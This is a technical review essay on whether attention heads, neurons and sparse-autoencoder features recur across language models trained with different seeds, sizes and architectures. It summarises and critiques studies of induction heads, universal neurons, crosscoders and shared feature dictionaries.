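The case that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models rests largely on recurrence. The measurements look alike at every model size, so the mechanism is probably the same. Olsson and colleagues acknowledge the main weakness of this argument, which is that large models have many more heads, and other circuits that combine heads across layers might form during the same period of training and account for more of the in-context learning.

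They trained each model only once, so their results show recurrence across sizes and architectures but not across seeds. Others have compared seeds in very small models. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, wrote in a comment published with the study that induction heads appeared reliably in two-layer attention-only transformers. His group replaced the heads' attention patterns with idealised ones. Making the previous-token head attend only to the preceding token recovered 99% of the loss caused by ablating it. For the induction head, a simple matching rule recovered about 65% of the loss, and another 10% once the rule also covered matches of two tokens in a row. The textbook description therefore fits previous-token heads almost perfectly but induction heads only fairly well.

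Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, compared four seeds of a two-layer model with 3 million parameters. For each token in a text, they estimated how perturbing each head's weights would affect the prediction of that token relative to the overall loss. They plotted tokens with similar estimates across heads close together. As the induction circuit formed, tokens that an induction head could predict moved away from the rest. The plots developed similarly across all four seeds, with some differences.

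The position of induction heads varies more across models. In Olsson and colleagues' small attention-only models, they were in the last layer, but in the models with 24 and 40 layers, most were in the first half of the network.

### How much induction heads contribute

"In-context learning" can also mean few-shot learning, in which a model learns a task from a few examples in its prompt. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared two explanations of this ability, induction heads and function-vector heads, in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. The output of a function-vector head encodes the task, such as "give the opposite".

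To find function-vector heads, they averaged each head's output over many prompts for one task. They then shuffled the answers in a prompt's examples so that it no longer demonstrated the task. Finally, they inserted the head's average output and measured how much more probable the right answer became. The top 2% of heads by this score hardly overlapped with the top 2% by induction score. In seven of the models, the two groups had no heads in common. But function-vector heads typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, so the scores were correlated.

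That correlation can mislead an ablation study. When Yin and Steinhardt removed the strongest induction heads, few-shot accuracy fell more than when they removed random heads. But when they kept the top function-vector heads in place, removing induction heads from models with more than a billion parameters lowered accuracy about as little as removing random ones. Removing function-vector heads while keeping the top induction heads still lowered accuracy substantially.

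This does not refute the claim of Olsson and colleagues, who deliberately chose the loss-based definition. By that measure, induction heads also mattered more than function-vector heads in Yin and Steinhardt's larger models, although the gap narrowed with size. But the presence of induction heads in every model does not show that every model uses them for few-shot learning. In the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, both kinds of head had similar effects on few-shot accuracy. Generalising from models of that size would have led to a wrong conclusion about the larger ones, even though the heads recur. Yin and Steinhardt regard this as evidence against strong forms of universality.

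The two kinds of head also seem to be related. In seven Pythia models, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many of the later function-vector heads had first scored highly as induction heads, and no head changed in the opposite direction. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction may be a stepping stone to the more complex mechanism. They also consider whether these heads do both jobs at once, but this fits poorly with the finding that removing function-vector heads does damage even when those heads have little to do with induction. An experiment that suppressed induction heads during training could help settle the question.

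### Circuits during training and at different sizes

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed circuits through training in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They used four simple tasks, including indirect object identification and completing "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. At each checkpoint, they used an automated method to search for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance.

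Induction heads and name-mover heads each formed after similar amounts of training in models of different sizes. Most models had induction heads soon after 2 billion tokens. Name-mover heads, which copy the right name to the end of the sentence in indirect object identification, appeared between 2 and 8 billion tokens.

Individual heads sometimes lost their functions during training. In Pythia-160m, head 6 of layer 4 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at 30 billion. The main head for predicting the next item in a series, such as "Friday" after "Thursday", lost this function towards the end of training, just as a head in the last layer acquired it. The model's performance stayed about the same throughout. Since a function can move between heads within a single training run, it is not surprising that its location also differs between seeds.

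Tigges and colleagues then asked whether the algorithm had changed along with the heads. They worked out the indirect object circuit of the fully trained Pythia-160m, which has three steps. Some heads detect that a name has occurred twice, others use this to steer attention away from the repeated name, and a final group promotes the remaining name over the repeated one. For each step, they ablated its heads and divided the effect by that of ablating everything that could have influenced the same target. These shares were mostly above 50%, and above 70% for the final group. They stayed stable over training and were also high in models of up to 2.8 billion parameters.

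The algorithm seems to recur across Pythia sizes, with some variation in its parts. The larger models use duplicate-token heads, which attend from a word to its earlier occurrence, but Pythia-160m does not. The similar timing is harder to interpret because all the Pythia models train on the same data with nearly the same setup, so the data may determine when each head forms. Checkpoints of one run are also not independent networks, so agreement among them shows that a circuit persists but not that it would form in another run. Tigges and colleagues also warn that harder tasks may allow a greater variety of algorithms.

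### GPT-2 and Pythia on the same task

*Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) described the original circuit for indirect object identification, in GPT-2 small. Pythia's circuit has many of the same types of head, but one type, the copy-suppression head, has the opposite effect. Copy-suppression heads attend to earlier words in the prompt that the model is already predicting, and make them less likely. Given "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", these heads hinder GPT-2 by lowering the probability of "Mary", the right answer. Tigges and colleagues found that in Pythia the heads help, because they lower the probability of "John" instead. According to the researchers, both names are already strong candidates by the time these heads act in Pythia, and the heads suppress the one that occurs more often.

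Whether the two families share a mechanism here depends on how specifically the mechanism is described. The heads in both families suppress words that are already likely, but only those in Pythia suppress the wrong name. The low Congruity scores that Sun and Toneva found between the families fit the more specific description. A single ablation would show that copy-suppression heads don't hurt performance in Pythia, although someone who knew only GPT-2 might expect them to.

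Even one network can use slightly different circuits for different sentences. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) compares two sentence templates in a Pythia model, one with a single "to", as in "Marco gave a computer to", and one with two, as in "While Jack and Lewis were commuting to the station, Jack gave a stack to". Both circuits use the same head to detect the repeated name. When "to" occurs twice, that head also responds to the repeated "to" and sends this information through an additional head, apparently to distinguish the "to" that introduces the recipient from the other one. Two networks may therefore seem to have different circuits only because researchers tested them on different sentences.

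### When and where previous-token heads form

Trott's study of previous-token heads, which he calls 1-back heads, is one of the few to compare many seeds of real language models. For each head $h$ and a sentence of $n$ tokens, Trott calculated

$$R_h=\frac1{n-1}\sum_{i=2}^{n}A_h(i,i-1)$$

where $A_h(i,i-1)$ is the attention from token $i$ to the token before it. He averaged this over sentences from ten short stories, then followed the highest-scoring head at each checkpoint. His Pythia models had 14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters.

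In all of them, 1-back attention began rising sharply around step 1,000, or about 2 billion tokens. In larger models, it started rising slightly earlier, rose more steeply and peaked higher. The very high correlations between these curves call for some caution, because most of Trott's 16 checkpoints come from the first 1,000 steps, and any two curves that stay flat and then rise at about the same time will correlate strongly.

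Even in the smallest model, the strongest heads formed in layer 3 in some seeds and in layer 4 in others. Across model sizes, the strongest heads tended only loosely to be around the middle layers.

### Matching heads across retrained models

*Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (Bali, Stanley and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of attention heads across seeds, and it does not start from a known type of head. Bali, Stanley and colleagues trained small GPT-style models in 26 configurations. Twenty-four of these vary in the number of layers (2, 4 or 8), the number of heads per layer (8 or 16), whether the model has MLPs, and which of two optimisers was used. The other two are GPT-2 small with each optimiser. They trained 50 seeds of every configuration except GPT-2 small, which had five.

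For each configuration they picked one network, $m$, and looked for a counterpart of each of its heads in the same layer of every other network. The stability of head $h$ is

$$S_h=\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{n\neq m}\;\max_{h'}\;\frac{1}{|\mathcal P|}\sum_{p\in\mathcal P}\cos\!\big(A^{m}_{h}(p),\,A^{n}_{h'}(p)\big)$$

where $N$ is the number of networks, $\mathcal P$ is a set of 100 prompts, $h'$ runs over the heads in that layer of network $n$, and $A(p)$ is a head's table of attention weights on prompt $p$, written out as one long vector. A score of 1 means that every other network has a head with the same attention pattern. Because attention weights refer to positions in the text, the comparison is unaffected by the order of the heads or by any rotation of the residual stream.

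Heads in the middle layers were the least stable. In a model with 8 layers of 8 heads, the average score was 1.0 in the first layer and about 0.70 in the fifth. The dip was larger in deeper models. Allowing heads to match across layers raised the scores only slightly, so the missing counterparts had not simply moved to a different layer.

A score of 0.70 is hard to judge because even unrelated heads score above zero. Attention weights are never negative, and the first token can attend only to itself. For example, suppose one head always attends to the preceding token and another always attends to the first token. On a prompt of $n$ tokens, their patterns agree only in the first two rows, so their cosine is $2/n$, which is 0.4 for five tokens and 0.04 for fifty. Unrelated heads can therefore look fairly similar on a short prompt, which may partly explain why Bali and colleagues found that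 stability fell sharply as they lengthened their prompts from 5 to 50 words.

Middle-layer heads were also the least similar to the other heads in their own layer. If all the heads in a layer have much the same pattern, each of them will have a good match in another network, whatever its function. This may partly explain the near-perfect scores in the first layer. A fairer measure would be how much more similar a head is to its best match than to unrelated heads.

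### What the optimiser changes

Layers with larger query weights tended to be less stable in all 18 configurations with more than two layers, although the correlation ranged from −0.03 to −0.96. Bali and colleagues therefore tested the effect of weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every training step. They used two optimisers, Adam and a variant called AdamW, which applies this shrinkage separately from the update based on the loss.

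AdamW made heads clearly more stable in the 8- and 12-layer models with MLPs and in all the attention-only models, but made little difference in the shallower models with MLPs. Models trained with AdamW predicted text about as well as those trained without it. Training recipes with similar performance can therefore differ in how often their attention heads recur, so the optimiser is one of the things a reference class should hold fixed.

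AdamW may not make heads learn the same functions. Smaller query weights also shrink the products $q_i\cdot k_j$, which spreads attention more evenly, and two heads with evenly spread attention look alike even if they move different information. Comparing each head with unrelated ones would help test this too.

Bali and colleagues report that the residual stream was more stable than the heads that write to it. This fits the idea that different combinations of heads can produce the same result, as the swaps in Pythia-160m also suggest. But they measured the residual stream with CKA, which is unaffected by rotations, and the heads with cosine similarity. The two scales are not comparable, so the size of the difference means little.

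They also conclude that unstable heads become more important in deeper layers. If that is true, recurrence would be harder to rely on, because the heads that matter most would be the hardest to find again in another network. They tested this conclusion by ablating each head and correlating the damage to the model's predictions with the head's stability, one layer at a time. The correlations were small and noisy, but tended to become more negative in later layers. With only 8 to 16 heads per layer, this is weak evidence.

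### What attention patterns leave out

An attention pattern shows where a head reads from, but not what it writes. In their models with more than 16 layers, Olsson and colleagues found a few heads that attend exactly as induction heads do but make the token they attend to less likely. Comparing attention patterns would match such a head with an induction head, although the two have opposite effects. The pattern also doesn't show how the network produced it. An induction head that relies on a previous-token head can have the same pattern as one that uses pointer arithmetic.

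The choice of prompts can also hide differences between heads. Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, studied how Pythia models work out the meaning of ambiguous words, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". In the 14-million-parameter model, two heads in layer 3 attended strongly from "lamb" to the word that settles its meaning, so both looked like heads for resolving ambiguity. When the researchers put "sort of" between the two words, one head still attended to "friendly", but the other attended mainly to "of". The second head had mostly been attending to whatever word came immediately before.

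The head that passed this test failed another because it did not attend consistently to the deciding word when that word was a verb. The model with 410 million parameters had several heads that passed both tests, but ablating heads had about 30 times as much effect on the smaller model's handling of ambiguous words as on the larger one's. Rivière and Trott think that other heads in the larger model may perform some of the same function, so a head can have a very general function even if removing it has little effect.

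## How many neurons and features recur across language models

Estimates of how much recurs across language models range from about 1% to nearly everything, depending largely on what researchers count. In models that differ only in their random seed, a few per cent of individual neurons have close counterparts. Yet one dictionary of features can describe four models from different developers almost as well as four separate dictionaries.

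### Single neurons in GPT-2

Neurons here are the hidden units of a transformer's MLP layers. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, looked for matching neurons across five seeds each of GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium. They ran 100 million tokens of text through the models and correlated each neuron's activations in one seed with those of every neuron in the other four.

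As a baseline for chance matches, Gurnee and colleagues mixed the neurons of each layer in the other model with a random matrix, which acts approximately as a rotation, and looked for the best match among the mixtures. For neuron $i$, the excess correlation is

$$\varrho_i=\frac1{|M|}\sum_{m\in M}\Big(\max_j\rho^{m}_{i,j}-\max_j\bar\rho^{m}_{i,j}\Big)$$

where $M$ is the set of other models, $\rho$ is the correlation with a real neuron and $\bar\rho$ the correlation with a mixture. A neuron counts as universal if $\varrho_i$ is above 0.5. For example, a neuron whose best matches average 0.8 passes if the mixtures average 0.25, but not if they average 0.4. The baseline tests whether single neurons match better than arbitrary directions do. It does not test whether a match depends on training, which would require networks with random weights.

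In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) passed, compared with 1.26% in Pythia-160m and 4.16% in GPT-2 small. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that larger models may have proportionally fewer universal neurons. But size cannot be the whole explanation, because Pythia-160m is about as large as GPT-2 small and has less than a third the proportion of universal neurons.

A neuron's best correlation with any neuron in another model varied little from one seed to another. The gap between the highest and lowest of these best correlations across the four other models averaged 0.05 for all neurons and 0.11 for universal ones. So a neuron with a close counterpart in one seed usually has one in the others, and checking a second seed adds less information than checking the first.

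### What universal neurons do

Gurnee and colleagues used several hundred automated tests to sort the universal neurons into families. Neurons in the most common family respond to a particular word or part of a word, and are mostly in the first two layers. Some of these respond to a single letter and, more weakly, to tokens that begin with it. Such neurons exist for 18 of the 26 letters. Other universal neurons respond to the previous token, to the position in the text, or to grammatical properties such as negation and plurals. Others respond to topics, including one each for places in Canada, Japan and Latin America.

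A neuron's output weights indicate how it affects the model's predictions. Prediction neurons make a coherent set of tokens more likely, such as years between 1700 and 2050, while suppression neurons make such a set less likely. Suppression neurons tend to be active when the next token does belong to the set, which suggests that they temper a prediction the model has already made.

One neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 medium has very large weights but almost no direct effect on which token the model favours. It adds a large vector to the residual stream in a direction that the output matrix nearly ignores. This increases the size of the residual stream, so the normalisation step before the output shrinks everything else. The probabilities become more even, while the ranking of the right token stays mostly the same. When the researchers fixed this neuron at higher values, the model generally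 became less certain, though in some cases it became more certain. Other neurons can switch an attention head off by making it attend to the first token of the text, where it usually reads a vector too small to matter.

The distribution of neuron roles across layers recurs more reliably than individual neurons. In all five seeds of GPT-2 medium, prediction neurons become more common after the middle of the network, and suppression neurons outnumber them near the end. Gurnee and colleagues found largely the same pattern in five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters. This resembles the weak form of the universality hypothesis, since the networks share the same kinds of neurons but only a few individual neurons.

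### When they appear, and what happens without them

Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, followed five seeds of GPT-2 small through training. They used 5 million tokens and applied the threshold to each pair of models separately, instead of averaging over the other four. The percentage of universal neurons rose slowly at every threshold they tried:

| Training steps | Excess correlation above 0.4 | Above 0.5 | Above 0.6 |
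|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9.58% | 4.74% | 2.00% |
| 200,000 | 10.99% | 5.56% | 2.35% |
| 300,000 | 11.33% | 5.71% | 2.41% |

Most of the universal neurons had therefore formed by the first checkpoint, a quarter of the way through training. More than 80% of the universal neurons at one checkpoint were still universal at the next, and more than 90% in the last two layers. The threshold affects the count more than the amount of training does, since lowering it from 0.6 to 0.4 multiplies the count by almost five.

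Nandan and colleagues also set neurons' outputs to zero. Removing all the universal neurons changed the model's predictions substantially, especially when the neurons were in the first layer, while removing all the others had little effect. This would mean that about 6% of the neurons account for nearly all of the MLP layers' effect on predictions, which is hard to believe. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), the blogger inneratom-ai measured what share of their neurons 23 newer models need on each token to keep the rise in loss within 2.9%. Models in the Gemma 3 family needed between 21.5% and 37.9%, even though the choice of neurons could change with every token. These models differ from GPT-2, but the contrast is large enough that the GPT-2 result needs replication with control groups of equal size from the same layers.

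Setting neurons to zero can also exaggerate what they contribute. Yavuz zeroed twelve neurons in a small Qwen model answering questions about capital cities, and the model's preference for the right answer fell by 27%. Replacing their values with those from other questions changed almost nothing, because the values were nearly the same for every question. The model depended on a constant signal that carried no detectable information about any particular city. Universal neurons could be important in the same limited sense, and replacing their values with ones from other texts would test this.

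### How a sparse autoencoder learns its features

If a network represents a property in a direction that runs across many neurons, a comparison of single neurons will miss it. Researchers look for such directions with sparse autoencoders. They first collect a model's activations on a large amount of text, then train the autoencoder to reconstruct them while the model itself stays fixed. For an activation vector $h$ with $d$ entries, the autoencoder computes

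$$z=\sigma(W_{\mathrm{enc}}h+b_{\mathrm{enc}}),\qquad \hat h=W_{\mathrm{dec}}z+b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

The vector $z$ has one entry for each feature in the dictionary, usually many more than $d$, and $\sigma$ sets most of them to zero. In the common TopK design, $\sigma$ keeps the $k$ largest entries and sets the rest to zero. Column $i$ of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is the direction of feature $i$. Training reduces the squared error $\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2$, and some designs add a penalty for using too many features.

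Many different dictionaries can achieve a low error, and the one that training finds depends on the autoencoder's initial weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Paulo and Belrose measured this effect by training two autoencoders with 32,768 features each on one layer of Pythia-160m, using the same text in the same order. They paired the features one-to-one to maximise average similarity. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner whether they compared encoder or decoder weights, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases. Only 42% of features met this standard, and only 30% did in a dictionary of 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B.

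Among nine autoencoders trained on the same layer of Pythia-160m, about 35% of the features in any one had no counterpart in the other eight. Larger dictionaries overlapped less, and longer training increased the overlap. An older design, which penalizes feature activation instead of fixing the number of active features, gave more consistent results.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and estimated, for each feature, the probability that it would appear again in another run. The average was about 0.75, which is higher than Paulo and Belrose's figures, as one would expect from a dictionary half the size of their Pythia one. Most features, however, had a probability near 0 or 1. Removing stable features damaged both the reconstruction and the model's predictions more than removing four times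 as many unstable ones. Unstable features were active less often, and their descriptions more often referred to fragments of words.

The directions of the unstable features differed from run to run, but together they covered much the same part of the activation space. If a model represents a property with two dimensions, such as a position on a map, one autoencoder might describe it with north–south and east–west axes and another with two diagonals. No single feature would match, although both pairs span the same plane. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this effect in synthetic data where they knew the true features. The overlap in GPT-2 is harder to interpret, because the unstable features cover roughly 60% of the available dimensions, and a subspace that large would capture about 60% of the variance of random directions. Stronger evidence is that a subspace fitted to one run described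 the features of another run nearly as well as those of the run it was fitted to.

### Correcting for unreliable dictionaries

These results set a ceiling for comparisons between models. If two dictionaries for the same model share only 42% of their features, dictionaries for two models could share no more than about 42% even if the models represented exactly the same things. Let $r$ be the match rate between dictionaries for one model, and $c$ the match rate between dictionaries for two models. Suppose the models have a fraction $s$ of their features in common, and that autoencoders miss a common feature as often across models as within one. Then

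$$c=s\,r\qquad\text{and so}\qquad s=\frac cr$$

With $r=0.42$, an observed match rate of 21% would mean that the models share half their features. This correction is only rough, because frequent and important features are easier to find twice and may also be more likely to occur in both models. Both rates must also use the same matching rule. Cosine similarity between directions doesn't work across models because their residual streams can differ by a rotation, as McCann found between Pythia seeds.

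Researchers match features across models by how strongly their activations correlate on the same text. Lan and colleagues and Junxuan Wang and colleagues each published such comparisons in 2024. Nandan and colleagues cite Lan and colleagues as evidence of significant alignment between models. In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) are more critical of this work because the matching pairs only a minority of features. The two descriptions are compatible, since unreliable dictionaries would produce low match rates whether or not the models agree.

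There is less evidence on networks other than transformers. Mamba, a state-space model, has no attention heads and carries information in a hidden state of fixed size. Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, credit Junxuan Wang's group with uncovering circuits common to Mamba and transformers. Their own results suggest a difference. They disrupted selected parts of the activations in a small Mamba and a transformer of similar size while each completed nine kinds of factual statements. Mamba's predictions became worse for all nine kinds, and the transformer's for only two. But they chose the parts by how strongly they vary with the updates to Mamba's hidden state, which a transformer does not have, so the test is weak evidence about whether the two represent the same features.

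### Training one dictionary on several models

A crosscoder learns one dictionary for several models at once, which avoids having to match features between separate dictionaries. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, trained crosscoders on pairs of models from different families, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. The two models divide text into tokens differently, so the researchers first grouped tokens into stretches that cover the same text in both. Each model has its own encoder, and the crosscoder averages the encoders' outputs to determine which features are active. Each model's decoder then reconstructs that model's activations from this shared set of active features.

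If $d_i^A$ and $d_i^B$ are the directions of feature $i$ in models A and B, its relative decoder norm is

$$\mathcal R_i^A=\frac{\lVert d_i^A\rVert}{\lVert d_i^A\rVert+\lVert d_i^B\rVert}$$

A value near 0.5 indicates a feature that both models use, and a value near 1 one that only A uses. This makes crosscoders useful for finding differences between models, but they have the same bias towards sharing as the joint dictionary for three vision transformers when used to count shared features. In synthetic data with known answers, Jiralerspong and Bricken found that crosscoders learned shared features before those exclusive to one model.

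A shared feature can also be mistaken for one specific to a single condition. According to *ChronoLens* (2026), which uses crosscoders to study how language changes, this can happen when a sparsity penalty shrinks the feature more in one condition than in another. To guard against this, *ChronoLens* uses a null crosscoder, trained on conditions with no systematic difference between them, and accepts the real crosscoder's results only if it finds at least twice as many specific features as the null one.

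Jiralerspong and Bricken also tested whether shared features have similar effects in both models. They took a direction that makes Llama sycophantic, found the shared features closest to it, and combined the corresponding Qwen directions. Adding this combined direction to Qwen's activations made Qwen sycophantic in much the same way. Because they had derived the Llama direction without the crosscoder, this result is stronger evidence of a correspondence than a count of shared features.

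### A nearly universal dictionary

Ognev and colleagues trained a single dictionary of features on four models of about a billion parameters each, from the Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 families. Training usually selects the active features using all four models jointly in half the steps and using one randomly chosen model in the other half. It also requires each model's feature activations to reconstruct the other three models' activations.

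The shared dictionary explained 80.3% of the variance on average when used on one model at a time, compared with 83.1% for separate dictionaries. Most features were active about equally often in all four models. Their activations correlated 1.8 times as strongly across models as those of separately trained features that the researchers matched afterwards.

Matching separate dictionaries suggests that the models share a minority of their features, whereas this shared dictionary suggests that they share most of them. The training method affects both estimates. Separate training can make common features look different, and joint training explicitly rewards features that all the models can use. The shared dictionary does show that a common description exists, with little loss of accuracy. But many dictionaries fit a single model about equally well, so finding a common one does not show that it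 is the right description of what each model computes.

A better test adds a model that had no part in building the dictionary. Ognev and colleagues froze the dictionary and trained only a new encoder and decoder, which reconstructed new models' activations nearly as well as the models' own dictionaries did. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) describes a related experiment, in which adapters translate every model's activations into a common space and one autoencoder finds the 32 most active of 32,768 features. Pairs of models used to train the autoencoder shared about 24 of these 32 features, or about 0.6 of all the features active in either model. The overlap was equally high for pairs that included OLMo, which was not used to train the autoencoder.

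Even so, all the models read the same text, and many features respond to particular words. An encoder attached to an untrained network might therefore predict many of the active features from the words alone. Heap and colleagues' work on random transformers suggests a control for this: attach an untrained network to the frozen dictionary and measure how much worse it does than the trained networks.

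### The same concepts in different layers

*What, Where, and How* (Wilam, 2026) compared two code models, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, starting from a fixed list of concepts determined by the grammar of programming languages. For a concept such as the `for` loop, Wilam wrote prompts that all contain a loop but vary in other respects, and kept the set $A$ of neurons that were active on every prompt. A second set of prompts put the word "for" in a string, a comment or a variable name, which gave a set $B$. The share of $A$ that is not in $B$ measures how much circuitry is specific to the loop rather than the word.

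Concepts ranked similarly in Qwen and DeepSeek by this measure, with correlations of 0.64 for 58 concepts in Python and 0.67 for 57 in Rust. The specific neurons were concentrated around layers 17 to 19 in Qwen but layers 6 to 7 in DeepSeek, whichever language the code was in. Wilam concludes that the same content recurs across models but is organised differently in each.

The evidence for recurring content is weaker than it looks. Wilam attributes much of a concept's score to the ambiguity of its keyword, which depends on the programming language and the prompts. Both models saw the same prompts, so this ambiguity could make their rankings correlate even if their internal representations of loops had little in common. The difference in layers is harder to dismiss, because it appeared in both languages.

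### The Platonic representation hypothesis

The broadest claim of recurrence concerns representations as a whole rather than counts of features. Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that as models grow, their representations converge towards a shared representation of reality, even if the models learn from different kinds of data. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis, after Plato's idea that the things we perceive are shadows of a deeper reality. On this view, images and captions both reflect the same world, so a good enough model of either has to recover the world's structure.

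Part of their evidence came from comparing language models with image models on captioned pictures. For each picture, they checked whether the other pictures that the image model represented as most similar were also the ones whose captions the language model represented as most similar. The overlap was greater for language models that were better at predicting text, but it was still far below its maximum.

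With $n$ items and $k$ nearest neighbours each, two unrelated representations share on average $k/(n-1)$ of their neighbours by chance, which is about 1% for 1,000 items and ten neighbours. Scores well above that indicate some common structure, even if most neighbours still differ. The extent of the convergence is in dispute. Ognev and colleagues cite a 2026 critique by Koepke and colleagues and treat the hypothesis only as a possible explanation of their results, not as something their shared dictionary confirms.

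Convergence of this kind would not show which mechanism a network uses, since two networks can compute the same representation in different ways. The hypothesis is also compatible with the evidence that smaller units match less often in larger models, because larger models may divide the same content more finely. Very coarse measures can also miss real differences between networks. When Wang and colleagues compared four seeds of their two-layer model, they noted a tension between wanting universality and wanting a method that can detect such differences.

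### Readable neurons need not recur

Researchers moved from neurons to autoencoder features largely because most neurons seemed impossible to interpret. In late 2026, several groups challenged that view. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, estimates that about 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Another 7% or so have two related jobs. Cammarata contrasts this with *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), which gave the median neuron in a small one-layer model an interpretability score of 0 out of 14. Cammarata warns that the new estimate depends on the cutoff for weak activations and on what counts as a single job.

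*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion study of another Qwen model, found that removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the model's expert layers raised the loss by only 2.9%. Given a short description of a neuron, a judge model could tell passages that activate it from random text with 95% accuracy. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic, found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts to the residual stream at the same time in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases. This is compatible with a neuron adding different concepts at different times. For example, one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promotes the word "John" when the text calls for the Gospel writer, but also when it calls for John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords.

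These findings remove one reason for expecting neurons not to recur, but they do not imply that neurons do. Cammarata observed that in image models of increasing size, a neuron that covers many kinds of car gives way to several neurons for specific cars. All of them are readable, yet the general neuron has no exact counterpart in the larger model. Suppose a neuron in one network is active, at constant strength, on every mention of a rare concept, and another network divides those mentions evenly among $m$ neurons. The correlation between the first neuron and any one of the others is then approximately

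$$\rho\approx\frac1{\sqrt m}$$

which is 0.71 for two neurons and 0.5 for four. After subtracting the baseline, even a division into two could fail Gurnee and colleagues' threshold. Some of the 95% to 99% of neurons that do not count as universal may therefore represent familiar concepts with different boundaries. The 90% and 1% figures come from very different models, so nobody can say from these studies alone how many.

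If neurons are interpretable, comparing them has a practical advantage over comparing autoencoder features. Neurons are part of the network itself, so a failure to match cannot result from differences in how the autoencoders trained. Both comparisons still face the problem that two networks may divide the same concepts differently. Researchers could allow for this by predicting each neuron's activity from a small group of neurons in the other network, as Li and colleagues did with image classifiers, or by comparing what neurons add to the output as well as when they are active.

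### Easier to explain, or better explained?

Gurnee and colleagues expected universal neurons to be more interpretable, and their results fit this. Universal neurons are usually inactive but occasionally respond strongly, as one would expect of a detector for one specific thing, while the activity of other neurons is closer to a bell curve. But responding to one specific thing could also make a neuron easier to match across models. A neuron that responds only to the word "on" is easy to describe, and its activations depend almost entirely on the text, so they will correlate very well with those of a counterpart in a model trained from another seed. Recurrence and interpretability could therefore go together because neurons with simple responses are easier both to match and to interpret, without recurrence making any particular explanation more likely to be right.

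Autoencoder features follow the same pattern. Paulo and Belrose found that features appearing in more runs had better explanations on average, but many that appeared in only one run also had good explanations, such as a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. High explanation scores are weak evidence, because many interpretability methods produce plausible explanations even for randomly initialised networks, as Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues emphasise in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025). A fairer comparison would pair recurring and non-recurring units that are active equally often and respond to equally varied text, then use interventions to test their explanations.

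A match also doesn't show which of two descriptions of a neuron is correct, just as it wouldn't have shown whether the neuron that might have detected either curves or clocks was detecting one or the other. One universal neuron in GPT-2 medium is active on medical text, such as abstracts from the biomedical research database PubMed. It might detect medical subject matter or the style of research abstracts. Researchers could distinguish the two in a single network by testing the neuron on informal conversations about illness and on abstracts about other subjects.

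About 98.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 medium fail the test for a counterpart in other networks, so for most neurons the lack of one is almost no evidence against an explanation. The same is true of neurons in the late layers of image classifiers. When an autoencoder feature fails to recur, researchers can check whether the dictionary is responsible by training several dictionaries on the same model. If the feature is missing from most of them but its subspace remains, an explanation that depends on the feature's exact direction is doubtful, though a claim about the subspace may still be sound. However, removing one behaviour from a model requires knowing which direction to change, and the recurrence of the subspace does not identify that direction.

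## Rival explanations of networks trained on permutation groups

Two research teams trained nearly identical small networks to combine permutations, which are rearrangements of a few objects. Each team found evidence for one algorithm across its training runs, but the two teams' algorithms differed. Because mathematicians understand the task completely, a third team could work out what each explanation got right and what it left out.

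### Permutations and group representations

A permutation $x$ of five objects moves the object in position $j$ to position $x(j)$. Doing two permutations in a row gives another permutation, and we write $xy$ for doing $y$ and then $x$. The 120 permutations of five objects form a group called $S_5$. A group is a set with an associative rule for combining any two members. It has an identity $e$ that changes nothing, and every member $x$ has an inverse $x^{-1}$ that undoes it.

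The network receives $x$ and $y$ and gives a score to each of the 120 possible answers $z$. The score of $xy$ should be the highest. There are 14,400 pairs of inputs, and the researchers train on 40% of them. The networks quickly memorise these and only much later start to answer the remaining pairs correctly, a delayed improvement known as grokking. With a single hidden layer of 128 ReLU neurons, the score is

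$$\mathrm{score}(z)=c(z)+\sum_{i}w_i(z)\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big[l_i(x)+r_i(y)\big]$$

where $l_i$, $r_i$ and $w_i$ are the weights that neuron $i$ has for the first input, the second input and the answer, and $c$ is a constant called the bias. A full explanation has to account for all of these numbers.

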